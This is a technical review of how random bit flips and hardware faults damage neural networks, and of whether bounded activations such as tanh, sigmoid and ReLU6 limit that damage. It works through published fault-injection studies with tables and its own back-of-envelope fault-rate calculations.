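A bit flip can make the weight between a hidden neuron and the score for the digit 7 enormous. If the enormous weight is positive, the network classifies an image as 7 whenever the neuron's output is positive, and never when it is negative. If the weight is negative, the reverse happens. A tanh neuron usually produces outputs of both signs, so the flip is harmful in either case. If the outputs are positive for half the images, accuracy falls to roughly 50%. Nearly all of the 500 weights should therefore be vulnerable.

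Whether the 10 biases count as vulnerable depends partly on their sign. If a positive bias spikes, the network gives the same answer for every image and accuracy falls to about 10%. If a negative bias spikes, the network can no longer answer with one of the digits, which lowers accuracy by about a tenth, right at the threshold. Five of the ten digits each make up slightly more than a tenth of the MNIST test images, and the other five slightly less. If half the biases were negative, two or three of them would probably not be counted, leaving 507 or 508 vulnerable parameters. Such a close match is partly luck, but the argument explains why a few parameters might be missing from the count.

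The ReLU6 network trained from scratch is also consistent with this explanation. Its last layer receives only zeros and positive numbers, so a spike in a negative weight can stop the network from predicting a digit but can't make it predict that digit for any image. Many of the negative weights should then fall below the threshold. The total should therefore be well under 510 but above the number of positive weights, which is perhaps 250. The actual count was 313.

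The result for the swapped-in ReLU6 network limits how far this inference can be taken. That network had 542 vulnerable parameters, so at least 32 of them must have been in earlier layers, despite the cap. A few of the tanh network's 507 could also be in earlier layers. For instance, a spiked weight in the first layer can saturate one of only ten channels across the whole image.

If the inference is right, 2.3% is the last layer's share of this network, not a general figure for tanh. A tanh network with a relatively larger last layer would have a larger share of weak points. In this network, engineers could then remove nearly all of the remaining risk by protecting 510 numbers, or about 2 kilobytes of memory.

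### AlexNet and VGG16

Hong and colleagues also tested two larger networks, AlexNet and VGG16, which sort photographs into the 1,000 categories of ImageNet. They replaced ReLU with bounded versions of it in networks that others had already trained, and did not train tanh versions. They estimated that flipping every bit of VGG16 would take 942 days, so they sampled 20,000 parameters, flipped only the top exponent bit of each and tested on a tenth of the images.

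They tried ReLU6 and a separate cap for each layer, set to the largest activation they had observed in that layer in fault-free runs.

| Network | Activation function | Accuracy without faults | Vulnerable parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ReLU | 56.5% | 47.3% |
| AlexNet | ReLU6 | 39.8% | 2.8% |
| AlexNet | ReLU, cap set per layer | 56.5% | 5.3% |
| VGG16 | ReLU | 64.3% | 41.1% |
| VGG16 | ReLU6 | 38.6% | 11.7% |
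| VGG16 | ReLU, cap set per layer | 64.3% | 12.1% |

ReLU6 lowered AlexNet's accuracy by 17 points and VGG16's by 26, presumably because both networks had learned to use activations above 6. The per-layer caps avoided this loss and gave almost as much protection. Later clipping methods build on the same idea.

The last layer may also explain the weak points that remain in these networks. In both, it has 4,096 inputs and 1,000 outputs, or about 4.1 million parameters, which is 6.7% of AlexNet. A negative spike rules out only one of the 1,000 categories, so only the positive half of the layer, about 3.3% of AlexNet, should be vulnerable. This is close to the 2.8% measured with ReLU6.

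But VGG16's last layer has only 3% of the parameters. Even if all of them were vulnerable, most of the 11.7% would have to be in earlier layers. A spike that ReLU6 has capped at 6 can evidently still ruin this network, although its poor accuracy after the swap may have made it more fragile. These results don't show whether a tanh version trained from scratch would do better or worse.

### LeNet5 with sigmoid

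Malekzadeh and colleagues compared ReLU with sigmoid in 2021, using a version of LeNet5 with about 132,000 weights. They first flipped each of the 32 bits in one weight of the ReLU network, one at a time. Flipping the top exponent bit reduced accuracy from 99% to about 10%, the level expected from guessing.

Some of these flips do less damage. Hong and colleagues' slides show a flip that turns a weight of 0.3504 into 1.2 × 10^38 and lowers accuracy from 98.5% to 57.5%. The damage depends on how many images activate the faulty weight.

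Malekzadeh and colleagues then injected 1, 10 or 20 random flips into one layer at a time, and repeated each test 100 times. The two convolutional layers were the most fragile. The first has only 500 weights, so the flips hit a larger share of them than in any other layer. That may help explain the fragility of the first layer, but not of the second, which has 25,000 weights, more than two of the three fully connected layers. The researchers suggest that a spike near the start of the network has more layers to spread through.

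They next replaced ReLU with sigmoid and retrained the network without changing any other settings, which lowered accuracy by about one point. They injected 20 flips at a time into each of the two convolutional layers, again in 100 runs, and concluded that sigmoid masked the faults effectively. They show the results only as plots, so there is no average to compare with Hong and colleagues' figures.

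The test was harder on sigmoid than on ReLU, since only the sigmoid network had all 20 flips in the exponent. At least one flip would hit a top exponent bit in 93% of sigmoid runs and 47% of ReLU runs. This makes sigmoid's better results more convincing.

However, the test put faults only in convolutional layers, where a sigmoid followed and limited the spike. It left out the last layer, where a network with bounded activations is weakest. Flips there would probably have made sigmoid look worse.

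The same study tried replacing max pooling, which keeps only the largest activation in each small window, with average pooling, which takes the mean. Accuracy collapsed less often, but still did in a few runs. This is expected, because averaging 10^37 with three ordinary numbers still gives 2.5 × 10^36.

### Sampled flips in newer work

*Comparing Application-Level Hardening Techniques for Neural Networks on GPUs*, by Esposito, Guerrero-Balaguera and colleagues (2025), is the newer study closest to a tanh comparison. One of its techniques replaces ReLU with HardTanh, which is linear between two adjustable limits (not necessarily -1 and 1) and flat outside them. The researchers retrained five networks with HardTanh and flipped single bits in randomly chosen weights, with 17,630 flips in their version of LeNet5 and more in the larger networks.

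For flips of the top exponent bit, the relative accuracy drops were:

| Network | Original activation function | HardTanh |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet5 | 39.1% | 9.8% |
| SqueezeNet | 42.1% | 20.6% |
| ResNet18 | 39.5% | 24.2% |
| MnasNet | 47.9% | 41.6% |
| MobileNetV2 | 16.7% | 7.4% |

The results for LeNet5 agree with the earlier count for ReLU. With ReLU, the average accuracy after a top-bit flip was 59.7%, compared with 98% without faults. If half of the flips did nothing, the other half must have left an average accuracy of about 21%, not far above guessing. HardTanh raised the average over all top-bit flips to 88.6%, and ReLU6 raised it to 75.2%. Over all the bits tested, the share of flips that changed the network's answers was 3.31% with ReLU, 1.84% with ReLU6 and 0.85% with HardTanh.

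MobileNetV2 is the only one of the five networks that normally uses a bounded activation function, ReLU6, and its original version lost much less accuracy than the others. It differs from them in other ways too, so this is only weak evidence that the bound reduces the loss.

HardTanh helped all five networks, but it helped the larger ones much less than LeNet5. It barely helped MnasNet, for reasons that aren't clear. Without faults, it lowered accuracy by 4.5 points in MobileNetV2 and 3.1 in ResNet18, but raised it by 5 in SqueezeNet. Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues also saw a moderate benefit in image segmentation, where the mean error over all sampled bits was 4.2% with ReLU, 2.6% with sigmoid and 2.3% with hard sigmoid. Hong and colleagues' twentyfold reduction therefore seems to be at the favourable end of the range. Their digit network was small and had no batch-normalisation scale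 factors near 1, which a flip can turn into NaN.

In *Reliability of Deep Neural Networks*, Ruospo, Pappalardo and colleagues (2025) confirmed that exponent bits matter most, though they did not compare activation functions. They forced single bits of weights to stay at 0 or 1 in a LeNet-like network and in Tiny YOLO, which detects objects in photographs. They sampled between about 7,000 and 9,600 faults in each layer. In the LeNet-like network, they counted a fault as unsafe if it changed the top answer or moved its confidence score by more than 5%. All the unsafe faults in both networks were in exponent bits. They warn that researchers must assess each network separately, since even an update to the weights could change the result.

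Mathematical proof could replace flipping every bit. *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (2025) presents a tool for proving that no flip in a given parameter can break a stated property of the network. Such a proof covers every input to which the property applies, while a test like Hong and colleagues' covers only the images in the test set. The tool works on networks with integer weights. When it was applied to small digit-reading networks, the middle layers were the most vulnerable.

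Counting single flips can also miss damage that requires several flips together. Hong and colleagues found that changing one weight's sign never did serious harm. But Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv (2026), in *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization*, disrupted networks catastrophically by flipping a handful of carefully chosen sign bits. Random faults are very unlikely to hit such a combination. If they did, tanh would offer little protection, because a sign flip doesn't change the size of a weight and so creates no extreme value for tanh to limit.

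## How does accuracy fall as the fault rate rises?

A network that runs for months can accumulate many flipped bits before anyone reloads its weights. To imitate this, researchers flip each stored bit with the same probability p, measure the accuracy, and repeat the test at higher values of p. These values usually span several powers of ten, so graphs of the results use a logarithmic axis for p. In a ReLU network with 32-bit floating-point weights, accuracy barely changes at first and then falls steeply to the level of guessing. With a bounded activation function, the fall happens at a higher p.

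### ReLU, tanh and step functions in one sweep

Bacellar and colleagues compared these functions in 2026, using tests based on MLPerf Tiny, a benchmark suite for low-power devices. Their networks read handwritten digits (MNIST), recognised clothing, picked out spoken keywords, or detected anomalies in the sounds of toy machines. The standard network had one hidden layer of 256 ReLU neurons and 32-bit weights. In each experiment they changed one property of this network and ran about 100 random trials at each value of p. They regard rates from 10^-8 to 10^-3 as ordinary hardware faults and rates of 0.01 or more as catastrophic.

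As the fault rate rose, networks with ReLU failed first, and those with sign and step functions lasted longest. Tanh and sigmoid fall between them in the paper's theoretical ranking. The paper gives the measured accuracies only in a graph, and the text describes only which functions failed first and last.

In the same study's comparison of number formats, 32-bit and 16-bit floating-point networks fell to the level of guessing near p = 10^-5, while networks with binary weights (-1 or 1) stayed usable up to about 10^-3. At that rate, the floating-point networks had lost roughly 62 points of accuracy on average.

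That hundredfold difference in p corresponds to a much smaller difference in the number of flipped bits. The digit network has 6.5 million bits in 32-bit form, so an average of 65 flip at p = 10^-5. In binary form it has 203,530 bits, so an average of 204 flip at p = 10^-3. The binary network therefore tolerates about three times as many flips, and each does far less harm than a flip in a top exponent bit.

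The most fault-tolerant networks in the study have no weights. Each unit takes a few binary inputs, uses them as an address in a small table, and outputs the 0 or 1 stored there. A flipped bit in a table changes that unit's output for only one combination of inputs. These networks lost about 2% of their accuracy at p = 0.1 and 8% at p = 0.2. They fell to chance only at p = 0.5, whereas the accuracy of ordinary convolutional networks had already collapsed at p = 0.01.

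Above p = 0.5, accuracy rises again in some of these table networks. At p = 1 every stored bit is wrong, so the first layer outputs the opposite of what it should. The second layer then looks up the opposite address in a table whose contents have also flipped. If opposite addresses originally held opposite values, the two inversions cancel. Only networks with an even number of layers recovered much of their accuracy in this way.

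### Explaining the cliff by counting

The number of top exponent bits that flip roughly determines the fault rate at which accuracy drops sharply. The calculation below illustrates this with simplified assumptions.

The digit network has 784 inputs, one per pixel, 256 hidden neurons and 10 outputs. With biases, that makes

784 × 256 + 256 + 256 × 10 + 10 = 203,530 parameters

which agrees with the 795 KiB that Bacellar and colleagues list as its size at 32 bits. At p = 10^-5, an average of two top exponent bits flip, and the chance that none does is about 13%. The output layer has only 2,570 of the parameters, so the chance of a hit there is about 2.5%.

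Suppose the healthy network is right 98% of the time and a ruined one 10% of the time. Let h be the number of bits that ruin the network if they flip, where a bit that ruins only half the images counts as a half. The mean accuracy over many trials is then

10% + 88% × e^(-hp)

With ReLU, about half the top exponent bits are harmful, so h = 101,765. With tanh, if we assume that a spike in the first layer does no harm and a spike in the output layer ruins half the images, h = 1,285.

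The ReLU figure is too pessimistic for MNIST digits because about 81% of the pixels in an average image are black. If the software stores black as zero, a spiked first-layer weight affects only the images in which its pixel is not black. Counting each harmful first-layer weight as 0.19 instead of 1 reduces h to about 20,500.

| p | Top exponent bits flipped, on average | Chance of a hit in the output layer | ReLU accuracy | ReLU accuracy, allowing for black pixels | tanh accuracy |
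|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-6 | 0.2 | 0.3% | 89% | 96% | 98% |
| 10^-5 | 2 | 2.5% | 42% | 82% | 97% |
| 10^-4 | 20 | 23% | 10% | 21% | 87% |
| 10^-3 | 204 | 92% | 10% | 10% | 34% |

When the mean accuracy is 42%, the simplest assumptions imply that 36% of the ReLU networks are intact and the other 64% perform at chance. The curve is smooth because it averages over these two groups, so the mean does not describe a typical trial.

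The plateau is partly an effect of the logarithmic axis. On an ordinary axis, e^(-hp) falls fastest at the start. The network keeps over 90% of its advantage over guessing until hp reaches 0.1, and less than 10% once hp passes 2.3, so most of the fall happens while p grows by a factor of 22, whatever the value of h. On a logarithmic axis, a smaller h therefore only moves the curve to the right. By this estimate, tanh moves it by a factor of 79, or 16 after allowing for black pixels.

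### Where should the tanh network fail?

The output layer of the tanh network receives one top-bit flip on average at p = 4 × 10^-4. At p = 10^-3 it almost certainly receives at least one, so the network should fail between these two values.

The last entries in the tanh column are probably too high, because the count leaves out hidden neurons that get stuck. Each hidden neuron has 784 weights, and at p = 10^-3 about 54% of hidden neurons have at least one weight whose top exponent bit has flipped. For an average image, with 19% of its pixels lit, about 14% of the hidden neurons, or about 35, would be stuck near 1 or -1 at once, and their errors would add up in the class scores.

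The count also leaves out the other 31 bits of each weight. If a weight starts below 2 in magnitude, flipping any of these bits leaves it below 2, so a few such flips rarely matter. But at p = 10^-3, about 3% of weights have at least one flipped bit, and some of them grow from a few hundredths to more than 1.

For 8-bit integers, the top bit also causes most of the damage, although flipping it changes the value much less. It accounts for three quarters of the error variance under Bacellar and colleagues' formula. *Statistical Modeling of Soft Error Influence on Neural Networks* (2022) found that injecting errors into the top bit alone and rescaling the result reproduced the effect of flips in all eight bits with a negligible loss of precision. The researchers used this shortcut to speed up their simulations of two image classifiers.

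Sigmoid and step networks have the same unprotected output layer as tanh networks, so by this count they should fail at similar rates. A step function that outputs 0 for half the images would halve h, because a spiked weight has no effect when its input is zero. If step networks tolerate many more faults than this halving explains, the extra tolerance must come from how stuck neurons and ordinary errors affect them.

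The first part of a tanh network's accuracy curve is also hard to measure. At p = 10^-5, only two or three trials in 100 should have a fault in the output layer, and there is an 8% chance that none of the 100 does. A small dip in average accuracy, or the lack of one, can therefore depend on whether a couple of networks had such a fault.

### Does the count match the measurements?

Bacellar and colleagues tested ReLU networks with hidden layers of 64 to 1,024 neurons on MNIST. At a fault rate of p = 10^-5, the widest network lost nearly 40% of its accuracy, while the narrowest remained robust.

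| Hidden neurons | Parameters | Top exponent bits flipped, on average | Predicted loss, simple count | Predicted loss, allowing for black pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 50,890 | 0.5 | 20 points | 4 points |
| 1,024 | 814,090 | 8.1 | 86 points | 49 points |

The version that allows for black pixels comes reasonably close, while the simple one predicts far too much damage. This suggests that the software stored black as zero. If it had rescaled the images so that black became negative, nearly every image would have activated about half of the spiked weights.

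A simpler explanation for the width result is that a wider network exposes more bits to flips. The paper instead attributes it to errors biased in one direction, whose contribution to the squared error grows with the square of the number of inputs. But each hidden neuron has 784 inputs at any width. Only the ten output neurons get more inputs when the hidden layer grows, and few of the flips occur there.

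The same objection applies to the finding that deeper networks failed earlier. Each extra layer of 256 neurons adds 65,792 parameters, so a network with six such layers has 2.6 times as many as the one-layer network. Deeper networks would therefore fail somewhat earlier even if errors did not grow from layer to layer.

The width result also limits the claim that floating-point networks drop to guessing near a fault rate of 10^-5. If a digit network with 1,024 hidden neurons lost only 40% at that rate, the standard one with 256 can't have been guessing. The claim is more plausible for the keyword and machine-sound networks, which take up 14 MiB each. With about 3.7 million parameters, each would have 37 top-bit flips on average at p = 10^-5.

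The simple count fits the results for a photograph classifier better. *Enhancing Neural Network Robustness Against Fault Injection Through Non-linear Weight Transformations* (2024) tested ResNet20 at p = 10^-5 on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. ResNet20 has about 270,000 parameters, so 2.7 top exponent bits should flip on average. If half of these flips are harmful, the network should be reduced to guessing in 74% of trials, and the mean accuracy loss should be about 50 points. The measured loss was 49.4 points.

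Tolerable fault rates are far lower for larger networks. *Ares* (Reagen, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) measured the highest rates that caused no loss of accuracy with 16-bit fixed-point weights, which ranged from 4 × 10^-9 for VGG16 to 6 × 10^-6 for a small digit-reading network. These two rates differ 1,500-fold, but they correspond to only about 9 flipped bits in VGG16 and 58 in the small network.

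### Other sweeps with bounded functions

The ResNet20 study also used tanh, but applied it to the weights. The computer stores a number v, and the network uses tanh(v) as the weight, so a spike in v becomes 1 or -1 before it multiplies anything. This reduced the accuracy loss at p = 10^-5 from 49.4 points to 2.55. The loss fell by a similar amount with 16-bit floating-point numbers, from 49.33 to 2.14. These results support the idea that spikes cause the damage, but they don't measure the effect of a tanh activation, which acts after the multiplication and can't correct a spike in the output layer.

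Older experiments compared bounded functions with each other. *On the activation function and fault tolerance in feedforward neural networks* (Nait-Charif and Ito, 1998) found that networks with a symmetric sigmoid, a curve centred on zero like tanh, were much more fault tolerant than networks with an asymmetric one. This is a reason not to treat tanh and the ordinary sigmoid as interchangeable.

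Salami, Unsal and Cristal (2018), in *On the Resilience of RTL NN Accelerators*, simulated a chip running a six-layer digit-reading network with about 1.5 million weights in 16-bit fixed point. They compared sigmoid with a function that is linear in the middle and flat at both ends. Sigmoid gave smaller errors for both stuck bits and temporary bit flips. They attribute this to most values being close to zero, where sigmoid compresses them more. Both functions limit large values, so the difference must come from ordinary errors. The results are medians over 1,000 trials, so they don't reflect rare severe failures that would affect a mean.

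Bounding the activations does not always help. *A Radiation-Hardened, Fault-Aware Quantized Neural Network That Self-Heals* (Ma and Bloom, 2026) tested six networks over a range of fault rates. The networks predict quantities such as house prices or the remaining life of an engine, and they used 8-bit weights and leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by 0.01. Capping the activations removed an average of 2% of the extra error over the whole range, and none of it at lower fault rates. With 8-bit weights, there were no activation spikes for the cap to remove.

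### What is a high fault rate?

A paper's fault rate may refer to bits, weights, neurons or whole registers, so the same percentage can describe very different amounts of damage. Esposito and colleagues criticise an earlier evaluation for choosing its rates arbitrarily between 10^-6 and 10^-1.

Debnath and colleagues state theirs per stored number, with one flip per hit, while Malekzadeh and colleagues inject a fixed number of flips into one layer, so the rate depends on the size of the layer. Some of these units convert easily into a probability per bit:

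| Stated fault rate | Size of the numbers | Equivalent rate per bit |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of numbers hit | 8 bits | 1.25 × 10^-3 |
| 1% of numbers hit | 32 bits | 3.1 × 10^-4 |
| 20 flips in a layer of 500 weights | 32 bits | 1.25 × 10^-3 |
| 20 flips in a layer of 25,000 weights | 32 bits | 2.5 × 10^-5 |

The last two rows describe the same experiment on two layers of LeNet5, with rates that differ by a factor of 50. Even after conversion, the figures aren't fully comparable if one test flips only exponent bits, as Malekzadeh and colleagues did in their sigmoid test.

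Rates per neuron are harder to convert. In the laser experiments that *SNIFF* (2020) describes, a fault replaced a neuron's whole output, for instance by forcing a ReLU neuron to zero. In the digit network, a rate of p = 10^-5 per bit gives 0.8% of the hidden neurons a spiked weight, so it affects almost as many neurons as a 1% neuron failure rate, and a spiked ReLU neuron does far more harm than one forced to zero. Salami and colleagues instead count the faulty bits in a single 16-bit register. A processor reuses a register for many different values, so one permanently faulty bit can corrupt a large part of the computation.

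Ma and Bloom define the fault rate p as the share of weight bits that have flipped since the last reload from a clean copy, so it can be compared with flip rates in real environments. They cite about 10^-6 flips per bit per day for ordinary memory in low Earth orbit. At that pace, the digit network would reach p = 10^-5 after ten days without a reload. It would take 400 days to reach 4 × 10^-4, the rate at which the first top-bit flip is expected in the output layer of the tanh version. These times are rough because sensitivity varies by about a factor of ten between chips.

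At an airliner's altitude of 12 kilometres, the cited rate is only 4 × 10^-11 per bit per hour, or 4 × 10^-7 per bit over 10,000 hours. Ma and Bloom conclude that their small 8-bit networks need no extra protection at that altitude. Over the same period, the digit network in 32-bit floating point would have an 8% chance of at least one top-bit flip, and VGG16 would have 55 such flips on average.

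## What if the fault strikes the activation itself instead of a weight?

Tanh limits the damage from a faulty weight because it acts after the fault. But a fault can also occur while the processor calculates tanh, or in the memory that holds the result, and tanh can't limit those errors. Bacellar and colleagues ranked ReLU last for large errors, assuming that the error enters before the activation function. The order can change when the fault is in the function itself. In one set of simulations, ReLU networks withstood more faulty neurons than tanh networks did.

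### Faults during the calculation

Breier, Hou and colleagues (2018), in *DeepLaser*, ran small neural networks on a cheap microcontroller and disturbed it with laser pulses, which made the chip skip one instruction while it was computing an activation function. They were studying deliberate attacks, but a skipped instruction has the same effect whatever causes it. If y is the correct output, the faults had these effects:

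| Function | Faulty output | Error |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0 | -y |
| sigmoid | 1 - y | 1 - 2y |
| tanh | -y | -2y |

The program computed tanh(x) as 2 / (1 + e^(-2x)) - 1. A fault made the chip skip the step that makes the exponent negative, so the output was tanh(-x), which equals -tanh(x). The same fault in sigmoid gives sigmoid(-x), or 1 - sigmoid(x). With ReLU, the program set the output to zero even when the input was positive. Faults in softmax produced either no output or invalid values, so the researchers could not derive a rule for softmax.

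They then simulated these faults in networks that read MNIST digits. Each network had three hidden layers of 500 ReLU neurons, followed by a fourth hidden layer of 15 to 80 neurons that used ReLU, sigmoid or tanh. Without faults, all 24 networks were between 96.6% and 98.3% accurate. The researchers put faults only in the fourth hidden layer, in randomly chosen neurons, and tested 800 images. To make a network misclassify more than half of the images, they had to fault about half of that layer's neurons if it used sigmoid or tanh, and about three quarters if it used ReLU.

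*Physical Security of Deep Learning on Edge Devices* (2021) covers the same activation functions and also uses a genetic algorithm, which improves candidate solutions by repeated selection, to find fault positions that are more damaging than random ones.

### Zeroed and reversed neurons

A calculation explains the difference between ReLU and tanh. Suppose the correct class leads a rival by a margin M, which is the sum of contributions from all the neurons in the last hidden layer. If a random fraction q of ReLU neurons output zero, the average margin falls to (1 - q)M. If the same fraction of tanh neurons flip the sign of their outputs, the healthy neurons contribute (1 - q)M on average and the faulty ones contribute -qM, which leaves (1 - 2q)M.

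| Share of neurons with a fault | Average margin left, ReLU zeroed | Average margin left, tanh reversed |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 75% | 50% |
| 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 75% | 25% | -50% |
| 100% | 0% | -100% |

With half of its neurons reversed, a tanh network has an average margin of zero, and with more than half reversed, it tends to output the wrong class. A ReLU network with half of its neurons faulty still has half its average margin. That average never becomes negative, but the actual margin depends on which neurons fail, so a few failures can make a small margin negative. Some faults in a ReLU network have no effect because the neuron's output was already zero.

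Sigmoid behaves like tanh because the fault also reflects its output, around 1/2 instead of 0. If t = tanh(x/2), the correct output is 1/2 + t/2 and the faulty one is 1/2 - t/2, so only the part that depends on x changes sign. Breier and colleagues found that sigmoid and tanh followed the same trend.

This experiment compares two kinds of fault as well as two kinds of function. If tanh neurons were stuck at zero, the network would lose only their contributions, and the average margin would fall to (1 - q)M, as with ReLU. *Towards Enhancing Fault Tolerance in Neural Networks* (2019) uses this fault model, in which a defect in a processing unit makes a neuron output zero. There is little reason to expect tanh to do much worse than ReLU in such a test. A sigmoid neuron stuck at zero causes an extra problem, because the fault also removes the neuron's average output of around 1/2, to which the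 next layer's biases have adapted.

El Mhamdi and Guerraoui's worst-case bound uses C, the largest error that a failed neuron can cause. For a tanh neuron, C is 2 if the fault can reverse the output and 1 if it can only set the output to zero. ReLU has no maximum output, so for a ReLU neuron that fails to zero, C has to be the largest output that occurs in practice.

Whether a fault reverses tanh depends on how the device computes it. *Design Space Exploration of Neural Network Activation Function Circuits* (2018) describes a tanh circuit built entirely from simple logic gates, so it has no exponential calculation for a fault to corrupt. But because tanh is symmetric around zero, the circuit passes the input's sign bit directly to the output, and a fault in that bit would also reverse the result.

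### Bit flips in a stored activation

A flip in a stored activation affects only one input, so researchers need a new fault for every image. *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021), for example, tested 500 sets of weight faults on 1,000 images each, but 100,000 sets of activation faults on one image each.

In 32-bit floating point, a flip of the top exponent bit can make a tanh output as large as any other number:

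| Stored output | After the flip | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | Very common with ReLU, rare with tanh |
| 0.361 | about 1.2 × 10^38 | Both |
| 1 | infinity | tanh when fully saturated, rarely ReLU |
| 1.5 | NaN | ReLU only |
| 3 | about 6 × 10^-39 | ReLU only |

ReLU is less exposed than tanh to this fault. If its pre-activations follow a standard normal distribution, half of its outputs are zero, and the flip changes them to 2. About 2% are above 2 and shrink to almost nothing. The remaining 48% or so become enormous, infinite or NaN, as do almost all tanh outputs.

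The harm depends on the next layer. In a fully connected layer, every neuron receives the faulty value. If an output of 0.361 becomes 1.2 × 10^38 and the weights are around 0.1 in size, the next pre-activations are about 10^37 or -10^37. Tanh brings these back to 1 and -1, but each result now depends only on the sign of the weight applied to the faulty value, and the layer's other inputs have no effect for that image. By contrast, a spiked weight directly saturates only one neuron. In a fully connected network, tanh may do no better than ReLU against these flips, and it could do worse because more of its outputs are vulnerable to them.

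Tanh should be more useful in a convolutional network. With a 3 × 3 filter, one faulty activation reaches at most nine positions in each channel of the next layer. Tanh limits the values at those positions, and the other positions in that layer are unaffected. With ReLU, the enormous values spread to more positions at every layer. Neither function helps if the flip is in the last hidden layer's output, where a large positive spike favours the class with the largest weight on that neuron.

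Flips in the other parts of a floating-point number cause much smaller errors. *RangeGuard* (2026) calculates these errors for bfloat16, a 16-bit format with as many exponent bits as the 32-bit one. Flipping the sign bit of x causes an error of 2|x|, and flipping any number of fraction bits causes an error smaller than |x|. For a tanh output, these errors can't exceed 2 and 1, respectively. The sign flip has the same effect as the skipped instruction in the laser experiment.

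One reversed activation is unlikely to matter in a large network. In *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep-Learning Neural Networks Accelerators and Applications* (2025), Li, Hari and colleagues revisit their earlier simulations of an accelerator running four image classifiers, in which they flipped single bits in the data paths and buffers. In 16-bit floating point, flipping a high exponent bit was likely to change the network's answer, particularly when the bit went from 0 to 1, but flipping a sign or fraction bit was not. When an error moved an activation in AlexNet far from its correct value, the answer changed more than 80% of the time.

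The study found that normalisation can also limit an error, though it did not compare activation functions. AlexNet and the similar CaffeNet have layers that scale activations down when neighbouring activations are large. Errors in early layers pass through more of this normalisation, and they were less likely to change the answer than errors in later layers. A third network, NiN, has no normalisation layers, and the position of the error made little difference there.

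The number format also mattered more in NiN than in AlexNet. With 32-bit floating point, 1.62% of faults changed NiN's answer, compared with 0.28% in 16-bit, where no finite value can exceed 65,504. For AlexNet the figures were 0.38% and 0.32%. AlexNet's normalisation may be the reason, since it would already have reduced the largest errors, but the two networks differ in other ways too.

### Why tanh outputs suit fixed-point storage

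A fixed-point number has a set number of integer bits, for the whole-number part, and fraction bits. Tanh outputs need no integer bits if 1 is rounded down slightly to fit. If the device stores them with only a sign bit and fraction bits, in the usual signed format, no single flip can change an output by more than 1. The sign bit counts for -1 in this format, so flipping it changes 0.36 to -0.64, not -0.36. ReLU outputs need enough integer bits for the largest activation. With 5 integer bits, one flip can add 16 to an output, and with 21 it can add more than a million.

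Li and colleagues found that a 32-bit format with 21 integer bits gave wrong answers 260 times as often as one with 5. Their summary calls these exponent bits in floating-point formats, but the only formats of those sizes in their list of tests are fixed-point, so they almost certainly mean integer bits. They also found that the number format affected the error rate more than the choice of network did.

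Experiments with physical faults in weights also suggest that the format matters. In *The Weight of a Bit* (2026), electromagnetic pulses disturbed networks while they were running. Accuracy fell gradually for some combinations of network and format, but dropped sharply after a few faults for others.

Salami and colleagues simulated an accelerator and injected faults into its registers, which hold numbers briefly between steps. Faults in the registers for the inputs to each multiplication caused the least error. Those inputs were between 0 and 1, so they had no integer bits. In the later layers, they were presumably the outputs of the previous layer's sigmoid, which makes this result the closest hardware evidence for the advantage of storing bounded activations in a narrow format.

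The most sensitive registers held intermediate results, such as the products that the accelerator adds up to form a pre-activation. The sums of these products can be large even if every activation is small, so these registers had the most integer bits. A bounded activation function can still limit errors in them, because it acts afterwards.

Within each register, sign bits were the most sensitive, followed by integer bits and then fraction bits. Li and colleagues found sign flips fairly harmless in floating point, where a flip leaves the size of the number unchanged. But in Salami and colleagues' format, flipping the sign bit changes the number more than flipping any other bit.

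Bits stuck at 1 did more damage than bits stuck at 0. The registers held about 6.5 times as many zeros as ones, so a bit stuck at 0 usually had the right value already. Temporary flips were worse in later layers, where fewer activation functions remained to mask them, but permanent faults were worse in earlier layers, because those layers were larger and used the faulty register for longer.

Salami and colleagues compared only bounded functions, so their experiments don't show whether a bound helps.

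A narrow format has no advantage if the device stores every number in the same wide format. In *A Low-cost Fault Corrector for Deep Neural Networks through Range Restriction*, Chen, Li and Pattabiraman (2020) used 32-bit fixed point and flipped random bits in the results of individual operations, including those that follow the activation function. They retrained five networks with tanh to see whether it would help as much as it had against memory faults. Each test used 10 inputs and thousands of random flips, and left out the last fully connected layer.

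Switching to tanh prevented only 31.54% of the wrong outputs. This figure seems to be an average that includes networks that already used tanh, so the benefit for the ReLU networks was probably larger. The researchers' own method, which limits values after several types of operation, prevented 97.05%.

In one of their examples, an error spreads before the next activation function can limit it. A fault changes the output of a pooling step from 2 to 1,026. The following convolution uses this value to compute every output channel, so one wrong number leads to many. If tanh comes next, it can make each error smaller, but it can't reduce the number of errors.

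### Detecting a wrong activation

Tanh takes much longer to compute than ReLU, so a random fault is more likely to strike during the computation. On Breier and colleagues' microcontroller, some activation functions took over 2,000 instructions, while their code for ReLU had about ten. This difference matters most in small layers. For a neuron with hundreds of inputs, the multiplications take far longer than tanh, so most random faults would occur during the multiplications.

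A fault during the computation of tanh can push its output outside the range from -1 to 1. If tanh is computed as 2 / (1 + e^(-2x)) - 1, an error that leaves the exponential positive still gives an output within that range. But if x = 0.05 and a flipped sign bit makes the exponential negative, the denominator becomes 1 - 0.905, and the output is about 20 instead of 0.05.

Ahmadi, Aghapour and colleagues (2026), in *MAED*, developed checks for such errors. For sigmoid, they use the fact that a correct output y satisfies

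y / (1 - y) = e^x

The program calculates both sides and reports an error if they differ by more than a small tolerance. This takes little computation because e^x and the e^(-x) inside sigmoid are sums of the same terms, with some signs changed. For tanh, (1 - y) / (1 + y) should equal e^(-2x), and the program checks this in a similar way.

To test the checks, they injected faults into the terms of these sums, with 1,000 random inputs per setting. A single random bit flip triggered the alarm 99.1% of the time for sigmoid and 96.5% for tanh. When the program skipped one term, the rates fell to 93.0% for sigmoid and 92.9% for tanh. Many of the injected faults, especially those in low-order bits, had little or no effect on the output, so some of the missed errors were probably harmless.

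The check for ReLU is much weaker. It calculates both ReLU(x) and ReLU(-x), and reports an error if x is not zero but their sum is. This detects the fault from the laser experiment, in which the output is always zero. It would miss a flip that changes an output of 3 to 3 million, because the sum is still not zero. The study gives no detection rates for ReLU under random faults.

The cost depends on the device:

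| Device and measure | tanh | sigmoid | ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microcontroller, extra clock cycles for the function | 0.005% | 0.13% | 100% |
| Graphics processor, extra time for a small network | 52% | 56% | 11% |

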